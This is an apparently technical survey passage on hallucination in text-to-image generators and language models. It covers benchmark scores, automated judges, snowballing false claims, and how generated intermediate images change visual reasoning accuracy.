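Scores fall sharply on harder prompts. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tests the limits of current systems with 801 prompts, including a set on world knowledge that covers subjects such as national flags and time differences between countries. On that set, Nano Banana Pro met every requirement in 10.5% of the tasks scored, and GPT-Image-2.5 in 6.8%. GPT-6 Astra, a language model that drew by writing code for a web page, reached 27.5%. A model that scores near 90 on textbook prompts may therefore still be unreliable on other prompts,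 and a picture drawn with code can be more accurate than one made by an image generator.

In *KnowVis*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote 240 prompts to state the necessary facts as direct visual instructions. The share of images that passed every required check rose from 27.1% to 40.8%. Some of the original errors apparently occurred because the generator didn't supply facts that it could draw, although the rewriting also changed how demanding the instructions were. Across the benchmark, generators were better at drawing the right objects than at connecting them correctly with labels, arrows and formulas.

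### Questioning a scene graph

Questions about requested things can't reveal what else is in the picture. Qin, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Hallucination in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, start by listing what the image contains. One program detects the objects, a vision-language model describes the colour, shape and texture of each, and the objects' positions give their spatial relations. Together these form a *scene graph*, in which objects and attributes are points and relations are the lines between them.

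A second program breaks the prompt into triples, such as (cat, on top of, sofa). A language model turns these into questions and answers them from the scene graph, without looking at the image. A wrong answer indicates a missing object, a wrong attribute or a wrong relation. Any object in the graph but not in the prompt is an addition.

Qin and colleagues tested the method on 12,000 images from three Stable Diffusion models. With GPT-4 answering the questions, it detected missing objects well, scoring 0.81 on F1, which combines the share of real errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. A perfect score is 1. It did worse on relations (0.67) and attributes (0.55), and worst on additions (0.45). The overall score had a rank correlation of only 0.27 with human ratings, no better than an earlier metric based on answering questions directly from the image. The graph shows why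 an image received its score, but any object the detector misses is also missing from every later step.

A generator prompted for a table tends to draw chairs and cutlery as well. The human raters could not agree on which extra objects were errors, and a better detector would not resolve that disagreement.

### Additions that nobody requested

Kasaei and Rohban argue that most evaluations check only whether an image contains at least what the prompt requested, which is a lower bound. They also want an upper bound on unrequested additions, which they call hallucination. The term's meaning isn't settled, and *InfiHall-Bench* (2026) still uses it for images that fail to match the prompt.

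They define their three categories as follows:

- *Object hallucination*: the image contains objects that are not among those the prompt specifies, such as pedestrians on "a street with cars".
- *Attribute hallucination*: an object has a property that the prompt doesn't imply, such as the smile and polished clothes of "a child".
- *Relation hallucination*: objects stand in a relation that the prompt doesn't entail, such as "a woman and a laptop" showing her typing.

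Taken literally, these definitions make almost every picture a hallucination, because a picture has to show details that the prompt leaves open. Kasaei and Rohban's examples suggest a narrower reading, in which the taxonomy describes a generator's tendencies across many pictures. The examples describe what generators do "consistently" or "always", and Kasaei and Rohban say that the relations they list "are not errors per se". On this reading, a single picture of a smiling child is very little evidence of a bias, which would show only if the children in a hundred pictures were all smiling.

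Questions that don't depend on the prompt can measure an image generator's habits. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) has a judge answer the same four yes/no questions about visual style for every image. A high share of "yes" answers across unrelated prompts would reveal a default style.

Judging a single picture requires a standard for what belongs in it. *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026) takes that standard from 1,300 published scientific illustrations. Its judge sorts the contents of a generated figure into things the prompt required, useful details that appear only in the published figure, and everything else. It then computes

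precision = supported elements / (supported + unsupported elements)

separately for objects, text and relations. GPT Image 2 averaged 0.70 and Nano Banana Pro 0.73. Text was much worse, at 0.48 and 0.51, so about half of the lettering these systems produced had no support in either the prompt or the published figure. That doesn't mean that half of it was false. A correct label that the original illustrator happened to leave out also counts against the generator.

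The definition of object hallucination misses unwanted objects that the prompt mentions. "The coach is as fierce as a tiger" doesn't call for a tiger, yet a generator put one on the team's emblem and banner. Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, call this *over-realization*. They tested eight systems on 698 prompts that mention something under a negation, in a character's thoughts, in a comparison or out of view. The systems drew it inappropriately in 41% to 73% of images. The researchers had kept most of the prompts because a generator had already failed on them, so the rates are higher than in ordinary use. When they replaced the mentioned word with a blank, the object appeared in at most 9% of images in any group, so the mention caused most of the additions.

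Metrics that reward the presence of every mentioned object make this problem worse. Huang and colleagues compared pairs of images made by the same generator from the same prompt, where only one image in each pair was over-realized. CLIPScore and two metrics trained to predict human preferences scored the over-realized image higher in 64% to 66% of pairs.

They also distinguish disruptive additions, which make the scene contradict itself or the prompt, from silent ones like the emblem, which fit the scene. That distinction suits illustrations, but for a picture used as evidence, the important distinction is whether an addition could change the answer, as extra oranges would if the question is how many pieces of fruit are in the bowl.

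### Reliability of automated judges

The judge in these metrics is a vision-language model, so it can hallucinate too. If it misreads a correct image, the generator's score is too low, and if it overlooks an error, the score is too high. The I-HallA study shows how much scores depend on the choice of judge. When InstructBLIP, an older model, answered the history questions, the faulty images from Stable Diffusion XL scored higher (0.648) than the true images (0.594).

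I-HallA adds a second circularity, because GPT-4o helped write the questions that it later answered. Human review reduces the problem, but GPT-4o clearly tended to accept wrong images as factual. Before writing the questions, it labelled each true image and each DALL-E 3 image as factual or hallucinated five times. It gave the right label at most once for 36 of the 100 wrong history images, compared with only 4 of the 100 true ones.

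As a minimal test of any factuality metric, the FAGER paper proposes that a true reference image should score at least as high as a generated one for the same prompt. On the science prompts, with the faulty DALL-E 3 images for comparison, the FAGER metric passed 73% of the time. VQAScore, a widely used metric based on a model's answer to whether the image shows what the prompt describes, passed 37% of the time and scored the faulty image higher in the other 63%.

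Newer judges are considerably better on individual questions. In *MDMR-Bench* (2026), three leading judges matched human decisions about 85% of the time over 5,924 checks. Yu and colleagues report 94.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the required checks in 480 KnowVis images. Their results imply that about a fifth of those checks were real failures, so a judge that approved everything would still have scored 79%. Gemini found 80% of the failures in one run and 74% in a repeat run with the same settings. GPT 5.5 found 69%.

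Judges assess some kinds of error less reliably than others. *ImagenWorld* (2026) reports that its judge was too lenient about unreadable text and misaligned layouts, and *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) found weaker agreement with people on images containing text. For counting, GenOlympiad has a model mark each object with a box, checks the boxes, and counts them with ordinary code instead of asking the judge for a total. If the boxes remain unreliable, it leaves the task out of the average. This avoids unreliable scores, but it may inflate the averages of generators whose pictures are too cluttered or illegible to check.

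A second judge can't fully solve the problem, because judges may share the same mistake. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) asked people and three models which of two images gave stronger evidence of a particular value. The models agreed with each other at 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but the best model agreed with the human majority at only 0.30. People called the two images about equal in 30 of 60 pairs, and the majority of models did so in 5. This task is more subjective than counting atoms, and people agreed with each other only at 0.30, but the result shows that judges can agree with each other while differing systematically from people.

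Automated scores are more dependable for ranking generators, since a judge's errors partly cancel over many images. In KnowVis, changing the judge moved none of the ten generators by more than two places. The top three stayed the same with OpenAI's GPT 5.5 as the judge, which eases the concern that the main judge, made by Google, favoured the top-ranked generator, Google's Nano Banana 2.

### Images used as evidence

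A good ranking is weak evidence that any one picture is safe to reason from. In the KnowVis test, the reported accuracy figures imply that about 5% of the checks Gemini approved were actually failures. If these misses were independent, a picture that Gemini approved on five checks would still have about a 23% chance of actually failing at least one.

An average also weights every detail equally. A diagram that passes nine checks out of ten scores 0.9 whether the failed check concerns the background colour or the length to be solved for. A rough sketch with several faults can score much lower and still lead to the right answer. Strict scoring catches a single error, but only if one of the questions covers it.

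The list of questions can omit a decisive detail, such as the colour of the blue stool. Suppose a model prompts a generator to show the room from the left, with the stool beside the table. Questions taken from that prompt cover the stool, the table and the viewpoint. A picture with a white stool passes them all and scores 1, because the prompt doesn't specify the colour. Most metrics for text-to-image generation can't detect this change because they don't compare the result with an input photograph.

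Reference facts don't fill this gap either, because a textbook can supply the structure of methane but not the colour of the stool in a particular room. The questions would have to come from the photograph and the problem given to the model, so studies of intermediate images also score how well the plan, the picture and the answer fit together. Even then, a judge would approve a generated image with a white stool if it mistook the stool for blue because the photograph showed a blue one.

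## How language models build on their own false statements

A chain of thought can go wrong before any image generator is involved. When a model writes a false statement, that statement becomes part of the text the model is continuing, so the model can rely on it in later sentences. This makes further false statements more likely, an effect researchers call *snowballing*.

### Where the first false statement comes from

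In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, none in the right season. A model can learn spelling from patterns in other words, but birthdays follow no such pattern, so it can't infer a stranger's birthday from the rest of its training text.

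This gives a lower limit on the error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from basic training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning uses an estimate due to Alan Turing: the share of observations that occur only once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be something new. So if many birthdays appear once, many others probably don't appear at all. The full result, which holds with 99% probability, is

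error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of facts that appear once, m is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), and N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples, the two middle terms add up to only 0.02. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the training text. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would have a large δ.

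Models also make mistakes when they have all the information. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives words as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore has an expected score of 1/365, which is better than the zero for "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

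They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of −3, and the model does better to abstain. The same group repeated the argument in *Nature*, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Human feedback can have a similar effect to the tests. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident answers, and that a model trained to earn high ratings picks up the preference.

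Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the emphasis on incentives. They argue that a transformer completes statistical patterns and doesn't represent facts or objects, so hallucination comes from the basic way it works and can't be corrected. Kalai and colleagues also trace the first errors to fitting a model to text, and their proof applies to any model fitted to text, not only transformers. The remaining disagreement is over whether better incentives could get a model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong.

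*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence relevant to that dispute, including a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can agree with the truth on every possible input. It also cites findings that larger models estimate fairly well whether their answers to multiple-choice questions are right. A model that can't answer everything correctly could still decline to answer if it had a usable estimate of its own uncertainty, so changing the incentives seems worthwhile.

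### How a guess becomes a premise

A wrong guess also affects the tokens that follow it. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55 and "No" a probability of 0.45, and it samples "No". The text doesn't show how close the probabilities were, and the most likely continuation after "No" is usually a reason why the answer is no.

Zhang, Press and colleagues named this effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They suggest that it occurs because the model continues text that people wrote during basic training, but in use has to continue its own text, including its mistakes.

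They tested ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

- whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, where the answer was always yes
- whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, where the answer was always no
- whether a traveller could get from one city to another using a list of 12 one-way flights, where the answer was always no

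With these fixed answers, a model that answered wrongly would have to support its answer with a specific false claim that the researchers could check, such as an incorrect factorization or a flight that wasn't on the list. If standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, testing for primes and tracing routes also take more steps of computation than a transformer can carry out while producing a single token.

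ChatGPT and GPT-4 tended to answer before explaining. ChatGPT began 98% of its replies with "Yes" or "No", and GPT-4 began 96% of its replies that way. ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 17%. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so these figures partly reflect a bias toward the wrong answer in each set of questions. In one case, GPT-4 stated that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9685.

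The researchers then asked each model, in a new session, about the false claims from its own explanations. GPT-4, for example, correctly answered that 9677 is not divisible by 13. On average, ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%. So in most cases the model could answer the smaller question correctly, but had made a false claim when justifying a wrong answer it had already given.

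The averages combine very different results. ChatGPT rejected 97% of its invalid flights but only 37% of its false factorizations. The factorization test is also easier to pass than it seems, because every number in the set was prime. Every factor the researchers asked about was therefore wrong, and a model that answered "no" every time would have had a perfect score. The flights are stronger evidence because the prompt included the complete list both times.

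Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question reduced ChatGPT's error rate from 60% to 9% and GPT-4's from 83% to 4%, which supports the idea that answering too early caused most of the errors. But errors also snowballed within the reasoning. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left city E when only two did, and its next step used the nonexistent flight. Among the few answers GPT-4 still got wrong, about 95% contained a false claim that the model could reject when asked about it separately.

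Both models are old, and many current ones reason at length before answering, so the error rates don't apply to today's models. Errors within the reasoning are now more relevant, because a longer chain has more places for a false premise to enter.

### Larger models make fewer errors but still compound them

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measures how one false claim affects the next in long factual answers. The study covers three families of open models, Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama-3, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training). Claude, Anthropic's language model, split each answer into claims, searched the web, and labelled each one supported or unsupported.

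The main measure is a relative risk:

relative risk = P(next claim is false | this claim is false) / P(next claim is false | this claim is true)

A value of 1 would mean that a false claim has no bearing on the next one. A raw comparison would be misleading, because a model that has learned nothing about a topic will write one false claim after another even if none of them influences the rest. Chakrabarti therefore also reported the results for answers that contained both true and false claims, where the model had at least some knowledge of the topic. For the four Qwen3 models in this analysis, the rates were:

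| Parameters | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.48 | 0.68 | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 0.39 | 0.60 | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1.71 |

The rate of spontaneous false claims, shown in the first column of rates, falls from 0.74 to 0.29 as the models get larger. The rate after a false claim also falls, but more slowly, so the ratio of the second rate to the first rises from 1.08 to 1.71.

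The results look less alarming if we subtract the two rates instead of dividing them. A false claim then adds 6 percentage points to the risk for the smallest model and 20 or 21 points for each of the other three. The added risk hardly changes between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, so the ratio rises over that range because the larger models make fewer spontaneous errors. The smallest model has a low ratio partly because it is usually wrong anyway, which leaves little room for a false claim to raise its error rate.

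Runs of false claims also get shorter as the models get larger. If the risk of a false claim depended only on whether the previous claim was false, a run would last 1/(1 − 0.80) = 5 claims on average in the smallest of the four models and 1/(1 − 0.50) = 2 in the largest.

Error rates also rise over the course of an answer. On one benchmark, the share of false claims from the smallest Qwen3 model rose from about 63% at the start of an answer to roughly 72% at the end, a relative increase of 14%. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it rose from 11% to roughly 28%, a relative increase of 153%. The larger model was still much more accurate at the end of an answer than the smaller one was at the beginning. Chakrabarti's opening statement that bigger models are less reliable is therefore true only if reliability means holding a steady error rate throughout an answer.

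A reader may trust a false claim late in an answer because the beginning was accurate. Automatic checks can also miss these later errors, because the model continues from a false premise with confidence. One common detector samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, since disagreement suggests a guess. In the four smaller Qwen3 models, its signal was 28% to 34% weaker for false claims that followed another false claim than for the first false claim in an answer.

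### Testing whether false claims cause more false claims

The rates in the table don't prove that one false claim causes the next. A model may have accurate information about a scientist's discoveries and very little about the scientist's childhood, in which case the false claims will cluster in the paragraph on childhood. To test causation, Chakrabarti intervened while the models were writing, using a larger model from the same family as a guide. For each possible next token x, the disagreement between the two is

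δ(x) = log p(x) − log g(x)

where p is the smaller model's probability and g is the guide's. (This δ is unrelated to the one in the birthday formula.) A token that the model gives a probability of 0.4 and the guide gives 0.01 has a δ of about 3.7, while a token they rate equally has a δ of 0. The average of δ, written μ, shows how far apart the models are overall. Its variance, which Chakrabarti calls risk, shows how unevenly the disagreement is spread over the possible tokens.

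When a false claim begins, the model's uncertainty jumps, then loses half of that increase within one token. The spread of the disagreement between the model and the guide takes three to five tokens to lose half of its increase. For a few tokens, the model's probabilities therefore look confident even though some of its likely next words are still badly wrong according to the guide.

The intervention reduces that spread. At points where the guide strongly favours a token that the model underrates, it replaces the model's probabilities for a couple of tokens with

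q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + ν·δ(x))

The squared term makes tokens less likely the further their disagreement is from the average. The ν term keeps the average unchanged, so the model doesn't simply copy the guide. The model then writes the rest of the answer, and Claude checks the claims.

| Model | False claims without the intervention | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 37% | 22% |
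| Qwen3, 8 billion | 35% | 13% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 22% | 9% |
| OLMo-3, 7 billion | 61% | 39% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 54% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 46% | 12% |

The reductions range from 35% to 74%. The answers stayed the same length and contained nearly as many claims, so the models didn't improve by saying less. Chakrabarti calls the reductions a ceiling, because the study tried several settings and reported the best one for each model. The figures for four of the six models are also based on only 20 to 23 answers each.

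The method needs a stronger model as a guide, which limits its usefulness and what can be concluded from its results. Anyone who can run the stronger model at every step could usually have it write the answer instead. Although the average disagreement stays fixed, the guide's probabilities determine which tokens become less likely, so some of the improvement may come from the guide's better knowledge rather than from preventing earlier errors from causing later ones.

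A second experiment tested the link between claims more directly. It applied the adjustment only to the tokens between one false claim and the next, and prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. But it used only cases where the second claim had already turned out false, and regenerating those claims without the adjustment would make some of them true by chance. The earlier table suggests how many, since the claim after a false one is true 32% of the time in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 40% in the 4-billion one and 50% in the 8-billion one. The adjustment prevented 21–28%, 50–52% and 33–39% respectively, which is not clearly better than regenerating the claim without it.

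There is strong evidence that false claims cluster, but only suggestive evidence that they cause one another. Zhang and colleagues provide better support for causation, since their models could often reject the same claim when the wrong answer wasn't in the context. Chakrabarti ran all the models with their reasoning modes off and excluded reasoning chains from the study, so its rates don't show how often errors will snowball in a chain of thought about a picture.

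### False descriptions of ordinary images

Unlike a model writing a biography from memory, a vision-language model still has the evidence in its context, so it could in principle check every statement against the picture. Older models often failed to do so. In *Mementos*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, a series of pictures of men talking on a staircase, two of them holding the railing. The model described one man in the first picture as holding a long strip of metal or rubber and playfully threatening another. It then described the second picture as the moment before the attack, the third as the attempted blow and the last as a friendly end to the fight. The researchers identified compounding false descriptions of actions as one of three causes of failure.

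Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, measured the effect with 4,973 questions about photographs. For each question, they used ChatGPT to write a detailed description of the photograph that contradicted the correct answer. They put this description into the conversation as if the vision-language model had written it, then asked the question. The model had access to the photograph throughout.

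As controls, they asked each question with no earlier description, after a true description, and after an unrelated exchange. The table shows the accuracy of four open models.

| Model | Question alone | After a true description | After an unrelated exchange | After a false description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion) | 71% | 89% | 65% | 15% |
| ShareGPT4V (7 billion) | 72% | 89% | 70% | 16% |
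| CogVLM | 75% | 93% | 75% | 3% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 78% | 88% | 75% | 20% |

The unrelated exchange lowered accuracy only slightly, so the conversation's added length can't explain the large drop. True descriptions raised accuracy, which suggests that these models took the answer from the text whenever the text contained one. When the description was false, CogVLM switched to the false answer on 93% of the questions it had answered correctly without the description.

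The 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and ShareGPT4V did no better than the smaller ones. GPT-4V was much more resistant, falling only from 60% to 52%, and its replies sometimes corrected the false description. Descriptions of objects that weren't in the picture misled the models most, and nearly all the affected answers changed to match.

Because the researchers wrote the false descriptions, these figures measure what happens after an error rather than how often models make one. A smaller test used false statements that GPT-4V and two open models had produced themselves. More than 59% of the answers that had been correct without the description changed to match the false statement. These models are several generations old, so accuracy would probably drop much less in a current system.

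Telling the models to answer from the image didn't help, and LLaVA-1.5 slipped from 15% to 13%. Zhong and colleagues had more success by changing how the model chooses its words. Their method computes the scores for the next token twice, once with the earlier conversation and once with only the image and the current question, and blends them:

blended score = α · (score without the conversation) + (1 − α) · (score with it)

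The weight α increases when the image makes a large difference to the answer, so the model can still use the conversation to answer questions about it. The method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy after a false description from 15% to 33%, less than half of the 71% it reached with the question alone. It also assumes that the image is correct, but an intermediate image may be wrong.

### Early mistakes in long visual reasoning

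Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HopChain*, studied errors that a much newer model made on its own. They collected 20 wrong answers on each of 24 benchmarks from a version of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large vision-language model from Alibaba. Annotators compared each response with the correct answer and labelled the main cause of failure. Perception errors were the most common, followed by reasoning errors. Missing knowledge and hallucination caused fewer failures.

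In one example, a model was asked for the total number of dots on five ladybirds. It counted one dot too many on three of them, then added its counts correctly and answered 22 instead of 19, so checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the mistake. In another example, the model described a car's position correctly in each of three pictures but concluded that the car was leaving a parking space when it was entering one. Looking at the pictures again would not have fixed this error, because it was in the inference.

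The labels give one main cause per response, so they don't measure how often an early misreading produces later errors. The evidence that this happens comes from individual examples like the ladybirds. Wang and colleagues also cite two 2025 papers, *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* and *When Thinking Drifts*, as reporting that when models reason for longer, they can drift away from the image and attend to it less.

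To address this, they train the model on questions that require it to return to the picture repeatedly. In one question, the model must count a toy sheep's eyes, move right to a doll and count its eyes, find a word on a crumpled page in front of a second doll, and combine these numbers with others into a final total. The training rewards only the final number, but a mistake at any step will usually make that number wrong. Four annotators solved each question independently, and the researchers kept it only if all four agreed.

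Adding these questions to the usual training improved results on 20 of 24 benchmarks for both the large model and a smaller one. The gains could have come just from extra practice, so the researchers also trained the smaller model on shortened versions of the questions. Its average over five benchmarks was 70.4 with the full chains, 66.7 with only the second half of each chain, and 64.3 with only the last step. The long chain of dependent steps therefore seems to matter, although shortening a question also makes it easier.

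The new training corrected perception, reasoning and other errors roughly in proportion to how often each had occurred before. This suggests that the model's visual reasoning improved generally, but doesn't establish that the model became better at noticing a false statement it had already written.

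## How one generated image changes the accuracy of an answer

Adding one generated image to a model's reasoning usually makes its answers slightly less accurate, and on some tasks much less accurate. The most detailed evidence comes from Yu and colleagues at Princeton and Meta, who reported the white stool example. They compared each model's accuracy to its *text-only baseline*, which is its accuracy on the same questions when it answers from the original pictures without generating an image.

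### Thirteen pipelines on ten tasks

Yu and colleagues built 13 pipelines, each pairing a vision-language model with an image generator. Twelve of them combined three open models (the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, and GLM-4.6V Flash) with four generators (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-Kontext, Qwen-Image-Edit and Google's Nano-Banana). The other paired Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash with Nano-Banana. Each pipeline wrote one drawing instruction, generated one intermediate image and then gave its answer.

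Accuracy fell in 106 of the 130 combinations of pipeline and task. Across all 130, it fell by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but the change varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Subject of the questions | Pipelines that lost accuracy | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSTAR | Small objects in large photographs | 13 of 13 | −21.0 |
| Rover-TG | Reasoning across text and images | 12 of 13 | −7.2 |
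| MathVista | Mathematics with pictures | 13 of 13 | −5.3 |
| ERQA | Reasoning for robots | 13 of 13 | −4.3 |
| RoboSpatial, configuration | Where one object is relative to another | 12 of 13 | −4.1 |
| SAT | Spatial reasoning | 11 of 13 | −3.2 |
| ChartQAPro | Charts | 13 of 13 | −2.4 |
| VisualPuzzles | Visual logic | 7 of 13 | −1.3 |
| VisuLogic | Visual logic | 12 of 13 | −0.8 |
| RoboSpatial, compatibility | Whether an object would fit in a place | 0 of 13 | +13.1 |

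VSTAR accounts for more than half of the net loss, and without it the mean loss would be 1.7 points. *ViRA* (2026) describes VSTAR as a test of 191 multiple-choice questions about the attributes and relative positions of small objects in high-resolution photographs. These are the details a generator is most likely to lose when it redraws a picture. In several failures that Yu and colleagues show, the generated image had changed or dropped the object the question was about.

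Accuracy on VSTAR depended heavily on the generator. With the three open vision-language models, accuracy fell by 3.8 to 12.0 points when the image came from FLUX.1-Kontext and by 17.9 to 31.3 points when it came from one of the other three generators. Stable Diffusion adds noise to the photograph and then removes it, which may explain part of the drop with its images, but Qwen-Image-Edit, which is built for editing, lowered accuracy even more.

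Better vision-language models also lost accuracy. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the highest text-only baseline on eight of the ten tasks, but it had the largest average loss, 6.9 points. Moving from the smaller Qwen3-VL to the larger one reduced the average loss only from 3.4 to 3.2 points.

Eighteen of the 106 losses are under one point, too small to mean much on their own. When Yu and colleagues reran their automated judge three times on two of the benchmarks, its scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.97 points. But noise of that size can't explain a drop in all 13 pipelines on four separate tasks.

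Accuracy can still fall when a single model both generates the image and answers the question. The two unified models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro-7B, each lost accuracy on eight tasks, and they improved on different ones. BAGEL gained 25.7 points on the compatibility questions and 8.1 on MathVista, but lost 19.4 on VSTAR. Janus-Pro lost 9.5 points on compatibility and 9.4 on MathVista, and fell from 34.5% to 20.3% on ERQA. Its only gains were about 1 point on VisualPuzzles and 2 on Rover-TG.

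### Judging whether an object would fit

Drawing helped consistently only on the compatibility questions. Song, Blukis and colleagues (2024) devised these yes-or-no questions in *RoboSpatial* to test spatial understanding for robots. A typical one is "Can the chair be placed in front of the table?" Accuracy rose in 12 of the 13 pipelines, by up to 23.8 points, and stayed the same in the other.

Yu and colleagues suggest that drawing helps here because the question is hypothetical. A picture of the chair in front of the table shows the scene that the model has to judge, which the original photograph doesn't. Drawing lowered accuracy in 12 of 13 pipelines on the same benchmark's configuration questions, which ask about the scene as it already is.

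An intermediate image raised accuracy most for the models that scored lowest without one. The smaller Qwen3-VL started at 45.7%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss, and gained 20 to 24 points. The larger one started at 61.6% and gained 9 to 16 points. Gemini started at 76.2% and gained nothing. With an intermediate image, all 13 pipelines scored between 65.7% and 79.1%.

Those scores are not high for this test. Two older models that Song and colleagues tested reached 70.5% without drawing, and *ACE-Brain-0.6* (2026) reports 84.8% for a newer model specialised for spatial tasks. Drawing seems to have raised weak models to an ordinary score.

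The gain could also come from a bias toward answering "yes". A generator told to put a chair in front of a table will probably draw one there whether or not there is room. If these images push the model toward "yes", its accuracy will rise on any test where "yes" is usually correct. Comparing accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" with accuracy on those whose correct answer is "no" would distinguish this bias from better judgement.

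### Separating the image from the instruction

Unlike in the text-only baseline, the model writes a drawing instruction before it answers and receives an extra image. To isolate the effect of the image, Yu and colleagues ran matched controls with the larger Qwen3-VL and FLUX.1-Kontext. The conditions used the same original pictures, instruction and final request, and differed only in whether that request came with no image, a second copy of the original, or the generated image.

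| Image added before the answer | VSTAR | Compatibility | ChartQAPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.21% | 59.05% | 39.86% |
| A copy of the original | 58.64% | 52.38% | 39.79% |
| The generated image | 49.74% | 60.95% | 39.79% |

On VSTAR, the generated image lowered accuracy by 10.47 points compared with the instruction alone (95% confidence interval 4.71 to 16.75). It changed 28 answers from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right. The copy of the original had little effect, so an extra picture alone doesn't explain the loss. The model had the untouched photograph in its context throughout, so a flawed drawing can lower accuracy even when the correct evidence is available.

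The generated image did not clearly improve accuracy on the other two tasks. On ChartQAPro, it introduced 28 errors and corrected 27, so individual answers changed but the total stayed almost unchanged. The compatibility questions showed the clearest benefit in the main results, but in this pipeline the image raised accuracy by only 1.90 points over the instruction alone, and the confidence interval, from −5.71 to 8.57, includes zero. Accuracy was 8.57 points higher with the generated image than with a copy of the original, mostly because the copy lowered accuracy.

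Yu and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage with a better instruction, which told the model to ask the generator to preserve every object, number, label and spatial relation needed for the answer. The generator still lost the details, and the model's accuracy on VSTAR fell from 62.83% with the instruction alone to 52.88% with the resulting image, a loss of 9.95 points.

Answers were much more accurate with real crops than with generated ones. In 43 of the VSTAR questions, the model's output had explicitly requested a crop or a zoom. Yu and colleagues had the model mark the region to enlarge, then cut that region out of the original photograph and enlarged it. Accuracy was 72.09% with the real crop and 51.16% with the generator's version. The 20.93-point difference has a wide confidence interval, from 4.65 to 37.21, because there were so few questions.

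With the instruction alone, the model answered 69.77% of the same 43 questions correctly, one fewer than with the crop. So cropping mainly avoided the harm that generation caused, and there is little sign that it helped the model see better. On 21 compatibility questions where the model asked for a crop or zoom, it scored 47.62% with real crops, 52.38% with generated images and 66.67% with the instruction alone. A crop may remove the surroundings that show whether an object fits, but 21 questions are too few to be confident about this.

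Scores from these matched runs can't be compared with the main results, because the same model scored about 20 points lower in the matched runs under nominally the same condition. With an image from FLUX.1-Kontext, the larger Qwen3-VL scored 69.6% on VSTAR in the main results and 49.74% in the matched runs. The model also scored 81.6% when it answered directly in the main results and 60.21% after writing an instruction in the matched runs, but differences in the settings could account for nearly all of that 21-point drop.

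The way a program returns the image to the model also affects accuracy. The program can process the whole conversation again with the image in it, or reuse the stored computations from the first turn and process only the new image. With Qwen-Image-Edit as the generator, the first method scored 50.8% on VSTAR and the second 32.4%. Yu and colleagues couldn't explain the difference and used the better method for their main results.

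### The step that goes wrong first

Yu and colleagues examined 10 to 20 wrong answers from each benchmark they sampled and labelled the step that went wrong. Most of these failures (66%) began in the text, with a bad drawing instruction, before the generator drew anything. A faulty image caused 28%, and an error in the final inference caused 6%.

On the spatial, robotic, puzzle and mathematics tasks, a common mistake was to request a generic crop or zoom that missed the information needed to answer the question. Bad instructions caused 76% of the labelled failures for Qwen3-VL and 57% for Gemini. Qwen3-VL tended to write short, vague instructions, while Gemini more often wrote text resembling code for an image editor.

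On ChartQAPro and VSTAR, by contrast, the instruction often identified the right detail but the generator failed to preserve it. Faulty images caused 50% to 90% of the labelled failures on those benchmarks. VSTAR also had by far the largest drop in accuracy, so faulty images can account for much of the lost accuracy even when bad instructions are the most common first error.

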